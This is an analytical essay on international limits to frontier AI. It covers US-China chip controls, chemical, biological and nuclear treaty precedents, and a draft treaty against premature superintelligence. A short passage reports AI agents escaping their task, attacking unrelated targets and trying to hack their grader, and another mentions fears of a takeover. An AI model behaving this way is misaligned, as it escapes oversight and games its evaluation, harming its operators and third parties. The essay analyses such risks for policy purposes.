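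The controls slow China down, which could help a deal by letting the United States restrain itself for a while with less fear of being overtaken. They also give Washington something to offer that China appears to want. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. Washington could loosen the controls as a reward for accepting a limit, and use the threat of tightening them again as the penalty *f*.

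But a threat to cut off supplies works only on a country that still receives them. If the United States already withholds its best chips, it cannot threaten to withhold them if China breaks an agreement. Bessent also reported few Chinese orders for the H200, as Chinese companies try to build their own supply. He thinks those companies are many years behind. If he is right, American chips will remain valuable to China for some time, but every Chinese order that goes to a domestic supplier still weakens the threat a little and makes China's computing power harder for outsiders to count.

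A government that faces new restrictions three days before a summit also has reason to suspect that "safety" is a pretext for keeping it behind. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths that American industry needs, and the two governments have not settled their dispute over these supplies. Brookings lists the relationship between the AI dialogue and chip controls among the issues the two sides still have to address.

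The chip controls probably help only if Washington is willing to relax some of them in return for a limit it can verify. It has given little sign that it is. Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and treated the restrictions as part of keeping the American lead. American critics of a trade could also raise the serious objection that chips are hard to take back. If China accepted a limit, bought a million advanced chips and broke the agreement a year later, it would keep the chips. Negotiators could reduce this risk by releasing the chips in stages or by renting out computing power that the supplier can switch off.

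### Democratic rights

None of the commitments so far mentions surveillance, censorship or elections. Requiring "human control" does little to limit these uses, because it does not specify which humans are in control or what they may do. For example, a police force that tracks dissidents with AI keeps the system under human control as long as an officer reads each result.

The two governments would struggle to agree on anything stronger. China is a one-party state that requires its chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The United States holds competitive elections and protects political speech, though no general federal law stops police from using face recognition. Both could sign a ban on mass manipulation but interpret it differently. Yuyuan Tantian argues for cooperation partly because deepfakes could damage social trust. An American negotiator might read that as a concern about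 fraud and forged videos before an election, while a Chinese censor could apply the same words to a true report that embarrasses the party.

A deal on dangerous capabilities would still protect people in both countries, whose rights would not survive a catastrophe. Companies and officials resist limits at home by arguing that democracies must build AI as fast as possible because China will, and a deal might weaken that argument. But a deal could also harm rights. Methods that train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas can also train it to refuse questions about the Tiananmen massacre. The United States has restricted sales to several Chinese surveillance companies because of their role in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and a deal that relaxed chip controls in exchange for safety promises could give the police there more computing power.

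Negotiators could avoid some of this by keeping the deal narrow, leaving the restrictions on surveillance companies in place, and saying nothing about "harmful content". A narrow deal would leave each government as free as before to use AI against its own citizens. Governments that want international limits on such uses will have to agree on them with other partners.

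## Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons agreements as precedents

The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), each of which bans a whole class of weapon. They also belong to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets them keep their own nuclear weapons and forbids most other countries from acquiring any. The BWC and CWC are useful to compare because they prohibit similar weapons in similar terms, but only the CWC has inspectors.

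### A ban without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It extended the ban to developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, and by 2024 it had 187 parties (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

No organisation checks whether the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention comply with it. Since 1987 they have had to report every year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports, and a three-person support unit handles the paperwork. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

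The Soviet Union was one of three governments that served as depositaries, or custodians, of the Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 to 1991 it also ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat. According to Wasil and colleagues, the programme employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned its scale from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

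Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on the lack of verification and the reliance on self-reporting. They are probably right about a programme of that size, because inspectors would have had a lot of evidence to find. A small programme would be much harder to detect. Vaccine plants and anthrax plants use the same kind of equipment, and a few frozen vials can be used to grow a stockpile within weeks, so inspectors might find almost nothing.

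In 1994 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it, and talks on a protocol began the next year. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a commentary on the talks, describes the central element as a system of declarations, on-site visits and challenge investigations. By 24 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had supported the chairman's draft.

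The United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol the next day. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) quotes the American view that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The chief American delegate, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still hide significant work in facilities it had no duty to declare. The two objections are compatible, because inspection visits could expose honest companies' production methods while a cheat worked somewhere else.

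According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), other governments thought the draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance. Some wanted to approve it without the United States, but the chairman, Tibor Tóth, decided that this made no sense because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. At the review conference that December, the United States alone wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiators on frontier AI could face the same problem, because the country with the leading companies also has the most secrets to protect.

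Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard to avoid the conclusion that two decades have been wasted. In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) returned to the subject and set up a working group to consider measures, possibly including binding ones (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations on seven subjects, including verification. A review conference will consider the recommendations in 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

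### Declarations, inspections and controlled lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

Checks begin with declarations. Each party sets up a national authority, which collects data from chemical companies and passes it to the OPCW. What a company must declare depends largely on three lists, called schedules:

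- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals such as sarin that have been weapons and have little or no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals with some commercial uses. An example is thiodiglycol, which goes into inks but also into mustard gas. A plant must generally declare it above one tonne a year.
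- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now an ingredient in plastics. The threshold is 30 tonnes.

The OPCW then sends inspectors to declared sites to check the declarations. Designated laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests, can analyse samples independently, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

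Any party can demand a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The accused state cannot refuse, and inspectors can start at 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Unlike under the consensus rule, the accused therefore needs a large majority to block action. Yet no party appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

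The treaty's main achievement is the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes held by eight countries. Parties had ten years to finish, with a possible extension to 2012, but the United States and Russia missed the final deadline. Ahmet Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that there was no legal basis for a further extension. After sometimes fierce debates, the parties let the work continue in return for more transparency. Declaring a breach would have been legally simpler, but it would probably not have sped up the destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023, eleven years late.

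States may not declare all their weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up the weapons it declared, but kept others and went on using chemical weapons. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, but the convention's parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Inspectors got much fuller cooperation only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

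Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Three OPCW reports confirmed the presence of a riot-control agent, which police may use but armies may not as a method of warfare. The reports did not name those responsible, and Britain wants the OPCW to do so. Russia has lost its seat on the Executive Council, but the OPCW cannot impose a penalty that would change how a major power fights.

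The chemical weapons ban has worked better than the biological one, probably partly because it includes inspections. The effect of inspections is hard to isolate, though, because states concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention after the Cold War, and chemical stockpiles are bulkier and therefore harder to hide. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier weapons, adds that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and that armies have conventional substitutes for most purposes.

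### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The lists determine what companies must declare, but they do not define a chemical weapon. The treaty text published by India's national authority, NACWC, counts every toxic chemical and the ingredients for making it as weapons, unless they are meant for a purpose the treaty allows and their types and quantities fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the three lists because water companies need it, but it became a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns.

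The BWC uses a similar test, which *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) calls future-proof. In August 2026, American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as E. coli. That work is lawful, but anyone who used the same method to design a virus as a weapon would violate the BWC, even if the virus were not on any list. A treaty on AI does not need to outlaw AI-designed biological weapons, because the BWC already does.

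The criterion would also work reasonably well for defining forbidden AI systems that have a single harmful purpose. If a military laboratory trained a model to find nerve agents that gas masks do not stop, the model would be illegal regardless of how much compute its training needed.

It would be harder to prove a hidden purpose. In chemistry, if an ink factory needs 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and holds 500, the excess alone gives inspectors grounds to ask for an explanation. Quantity gives no such clue with software, because one copy of a model can serve a million customers or one terrorist. The type of system can be equally ambiguous. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took a model that steered drug design away from toxic molecules and reversed its scoring to seek them. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

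The larger problem is that most developers of general-purpose models have no forbidden purpose. A company that sells a model for writing and programming intends it for those uses, even if it could also guide someone through making a virus. The criterion would prohibit the user's project but leave the model legal. It would also fail to cover loss of control, since nobody intends a model to escape.

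Drafters could borrow from the EU's ninth ban, which covers foreseeable outcomes as well as intended ones. An AI system would then be illegal if its purpose was to help make a weapon, or if serious help with a weapon was foreseeable and the developer had not taken adequate precautions. This rule would suit general-purpose models better, but governments would have to agree on what counts as serious help and adequate precautions. The general purpose criterion is attractive largely because it avoids such technical thresholds.

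### The nuclear bargain

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

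India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Many countries without nuclear weapons also complain that the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that the number could reach 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, though American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb.

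The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs checks called safeguards to verify that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A country declares its material, and inspectors measure it, fit seals and cameras, and look for losses. For plutonium, they aim to notice quickly if 8 kilograms go missing, roughly enough for one bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that each country settles the details of inspections with the agency, so the treaty itself can stay short.

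The IAEA cannot punish states itself, but its 35-member board can refer a case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran, and inspectors found breaches once they knew where to look. Sanctions followed, then a 2015 deal that limited Iran's programme. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors could account for declared material but depended on outsiders to find what Iran had hidden. Mahley had the same worry about biological weapons.

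The NPT lets a party leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed the exit terms of this and other agreements, including the BWC and a START treaty, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. The terms mainly cover withdrawal by individual states. An AI ban meant to last only until researchers can make advanced systems safe would need criteria for ending it, which these precedents do not provide.

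### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, as Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited it as an example. The agency is an appealing model because it began during the Cold War, includes rival states, and monitors a dangerous technology while promoting its peaceful use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical systems the strongest precedents for enforceable commitments with inspections.

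Critics think the nuclear model depends on uranium and plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but people smuggle them, China is learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article also argues that even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. It recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization instead. This makes sense for ordinary AI products, but such bodies rarely deal with governments that want to break the rules in secret.

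*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many express doubt that governments can copy the IAEA directly, but Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because people can also learn from failures. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan. One of the works argues that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

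By that reasoning, an American proposal to freeze AI development now would look to China much like the Baruch Plan. An agreement to stop dangerous models from spreading to other countries might suit both governments better. But the other countries would have to accept that only some countries may ever develop frontier AI. At the Geneva dialogue in July, many governments were asking for more access to the technology, so they would expect a great deal in return. The "NPT+" proposal, also in Hatz's review, combines limited spread of advanced AI with norms for its use and a share of the benefits.

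### Where AI differs from weapons

*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is the harder case on most of them. The ratings are one author's judgement. Five differences matter most for a red line, and some can be addressed better than others.

A government that gives up nerve gas loses very little income, but AI is valuable to both companies and armies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* regards this as the most important barrier, because restricting military AI would require restricting economic AI. The CWC offers a partial answer, since it regulates a huge civilian industry that still makes phosgene for plastics. But it does not require chemical companies to give up their most valuable products, whereas a ban on training above a compute threshold would stop the leading AI companies from building the models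 they compete to build.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while companies build most frontier AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fairly good precedent here, because many chemical plants are private too. India's bill to implement the convention, available on Indian Kanoon, proposed requiring companies in relevant lines of business to register and having a national authority coordinate inspections and protect confidential information. Governments could do the same for frontier developers, which are far fewer than chemical plants. The harder problem is that these companies usually know more about their models than any regulator does.

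Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, and no inspector can get every copy back. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, because a stolen biological sample can also multiply, while enriched uranium cannot. Several works in Hatz's review argue that governments should therefore control chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. One, by Baker, argues that verifying an AI treaty might then be no harder than verification that has succeeded in nuclear arms control. Another supports chip controls but concedes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that published weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Chip controls could limit the training of new models if inspectors can monitor data centres, but they do much less about models people have already downloaded.

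The comprehensive ban on chemical weapons, the CWC, came 78 years after armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima. In both cases governments could learn from the weapon's use, but rules for the most dangerous AI would have to be in place before anyone deployed it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* conjectures that this leaves less time. Flexible treaties can keep up with new technology to some extent. The CWC's parties added Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the year after an attack with one in England, and the treaty's general purpose criterion had already made such weapons illegal. But flexibility helps only once a treaty exists, and negotiating the CWC took more than a decade.

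Diplomats who banned poison gas knew what it had done in the First World War, and everyone who negotiated the NPT knew about Hiroshima. AI has caused no comparable disaster. States have sometimes banned weapons before a disaster, as they did with blinding lasers. However, few generals badly wanted those lasers, so the ban is weak evidence that governments would give up a technology they consider essential.

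### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for such an agreement are "disconnected from reality". The article, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis on 31 August, sets three conditions for one. Leaders must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. They must all agree that it needs addressing, but Lewis thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States. The number of participants must also be small, which rules out starting at the UN.

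Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Biological weapons are even harder to regulate because so much of the equipment has peaceful uses. Earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was making weapons. Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this.

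Some of the political argument is now out of date. Within weeks, Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, so China was at least willing to talk. Neither the dialogue nor the channel commits anyone to a limit, so Lewis's doubts about limits still apply.

The argument about use is weaker. Lewis says nobody has used a biological weapon except in two small attacks, but Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk of infecting its own side may deter a government, but it does much less to deter a small group that does not care who dies. Such groups are also the most likely to need a chatbot's help.

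This also suggests the best answer to Lewis. Pacific Forum argues that open-source AI models able to generate dangerous biological agents belong to no single state but put all states at risk, which could force them to cooperate. As with other narrow limits, neither Washington nor Beijing would gain much by cheating. An agreement limited to this danger could require the few companies that build frontier models to test whether they help users make dangerous biological agents, and to fix any problems before release, without the need to inspect breweries.

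A red line on AI help with biological weapons might not need a new treaty. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of these weapons on its territory. The parties could declare that this duty extends to AI models that give serious help with developing them. Lewis also thinks governments should consider what to add to existing agreements such as the BWC, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The 2027 review conference could adopt such a declaration, but a single party could block it, and each government would still judge its own companies.

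## A draft treaty against premature superintelligence

Even with a declaration on biological weapons, companies could keep building more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty that would stop them. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. The institute is an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The draft is probably the fullest text of a development ban, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, and to stay well short of it until researchers can make it safe. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

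### Limits on training and chips

The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. The draft therefore limits training compute and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids having to prove a hidden purpose, but a company that trained a translation model above the limits without permission would be treated the same way.

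| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval by inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless authorised for something like medicine or self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

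For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. So an American company could not train even a mid-sized model without a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa.

The treaty would enforce these limits by monitoring AI chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely for permitted work.

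The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, which is too slow to be of much use to anyone evading the limits. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours at the same speed per chip. An annual inspection would therefore be useless at a large site, and the draft requires continuous monitoring.

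Authorities would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Normally, members could buy chips from each other and non-members would get none, which gives countries a reason to join. The plan would also mean dropping most American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it gives up the American lead.

### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on training compute becomes weaker as researchers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need about 4 × 10^21 in five years. That is below the threshold for reporting a training run, and 16 H100s could train the model in three days. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor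 home computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Another invention of that size, or an approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. A research office would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Members would have to prevent research on banned subjects, as well as its funding, teaching and publication. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

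There are fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

A newer problem is that AI systems now do some of this research. The draft leaves existing models in use partly because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption now looks out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. If he is right, governments would also have to check what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues foresaw that this would be more invasive than checking for new training, and perhaps impossible.

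### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others. A technical body under a director-general would run the monitoring and could tighten or loosen the limits immediately in an emergency, but these emergency changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed, even if every other member of the treaty objected.

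This arrangement should allow quick decisions, but it has a serious weakness. The whole council must consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected site or to a finding that a country has broken the rules, so either the United States or China could block inspections of its own sites and rulings against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter about inspections, since no country can stop one on its own.

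Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power to watch the other. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, whose intelligence agencies continue their own work. This probably matches how the two governments would behave anyway. But the treaty provides no neutral judge for the most important case, when one superpower accuses the other.

### From a complaint to an air strike

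A country suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the council could investigate. If it found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which include sabotaging AI projects by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Outside emergencies, a country must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and say what would end the action, and it may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. Any member may act against members or non-members without the council's approval. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto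 a finding against itself.

A member may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Unlike in older arms treaties, a withdrawing member must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. Given these conditions, a government might reasonably question whether the treaty gives it a real right to leave.

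Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all this at once, and they sketch six stages as one possible path:

1. The American and Chinese leaders rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
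3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under safeguards.

The two governments have so far carried out a few parts of the first two stages. They have an understanding on nuclear launches and an unfinished incident channel, but no pledge on cyberattacks and no advance notice of training runs.

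### When the limits would end

The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might lift the limits once alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, has succeeded for several years and experts agree that its methods work. That could take decades. Because the council decides by consensus, either superpower could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

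Lennart Finke's workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines this problem. It assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute, and rates seven conditions for raising the cap. "Accuracy" means that a condition reflects the real danger even when companies try to meet it only on paper. The other columns show whether everyone could tell it had been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

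| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None set in advance | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
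| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty. Only preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with things like cyberattacks and job losses, rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful output, and to raise the cap if they fail. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying this, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

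An absence of incidents would be easier to check, but it is weak evidence about models nobody has built yet. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.

Finke's closest precedent is START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. It had a 15-year term, which the parties could agree to extend by five years, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice, on the same grounds as in Scher and colleagues' draft. The Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing, and Russia took over its role. A later treaty, New START, had a ten-year term and a three-month notice period. The parties extended it once, by five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired. None of these terms depended on whether the nuclear danger had fallen.

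Finke would keep the fixed term and the exit clause, both familiar to governments. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the missing conditions for raising it. Finke would also shorten the notice period to four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the treaty started building one, a member could leave in time to keep its lead.

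Finke's plan is easier for a government to accept than an indefinite halt, but a country that wants to race can wait for the cap to expire. If the members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, a two-year extension also requires their agreement, and that country can refuse both. Companies would also know the expiry date in advance and could spend the last year stockpiling chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, deadlock keeps the limits in place, which is safer if they are right about the danger.

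### The slowdown calls of autumn 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies began calling for slower AI development on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). The statements came over nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

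Besides the faster progress, Amodei cited the July escape of OpenAI's agents. A swarm of them attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded its work. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

The executives did not endorse anything like the draft treaty. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to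 the extent that they could verify it.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and asked the United States to keep its chip export controls while talking to China. Scher and colleagues would give up those controls in exchange for China joining the treaty, so the two plans differ more than their shared language about slowing down suggests.

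Four days after Amodei's first essay, Harold Koh and Beatrice Walton responded with *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026). Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. He and Walton argue that the executives' warnings warrant urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

Some of that work could start without a new treaty. A state already has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice how this duty applies to a government whose companies build dangerous AI. It asked a similar question about climate change, and in 2025 the court answered that states have legal duties to prevent significant harm to the climate. Such an opinion is not binding and does not provide for inspectors, but the Assembly can request one without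 American or Chinese consent. It might help most with incidents like the July escape, where one country's AI damages another's systems, but it would do little to stop a training run that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Objections to the draft

The most obvious drawback of a halt is that people would miss out on the benefits of more advanced AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls losing a father to a disease that became curable only a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep today's models and that specialised medical research could continue, with exceptions to the training limits if necessary. This is only a partial answer, because general-purpose models also help with medical research. A halt would delay most of the benefits rather than eliminate them, but people who died during a delay of decades would never receive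 them.

The draft would also give two governments great power over everyone else. Other countries would have to open their data centres and accept rule changes on which they had no vote. Officials could also use the monitoring of researchers and computers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, since a superintelligence that did obey its makers might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it does not show that the council has to be so small. Adding a few members and deciding by majority vote would make abuse harder, though neither superpower would like it.

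Scientists would lose the freedom to study and publish on some of the central questions in their field. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defend theirs as narrow. They point to American law, which since 1946 has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a rule violates free speech. The rule would be harder to apply to AI, because nuclear weapons research began in secret government laboratories, whereas thousands of people already know how to train language models and much of the work is public. It would also be hard to separate research on better medical AI from research on better general AI, because the same training method often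 improves both.

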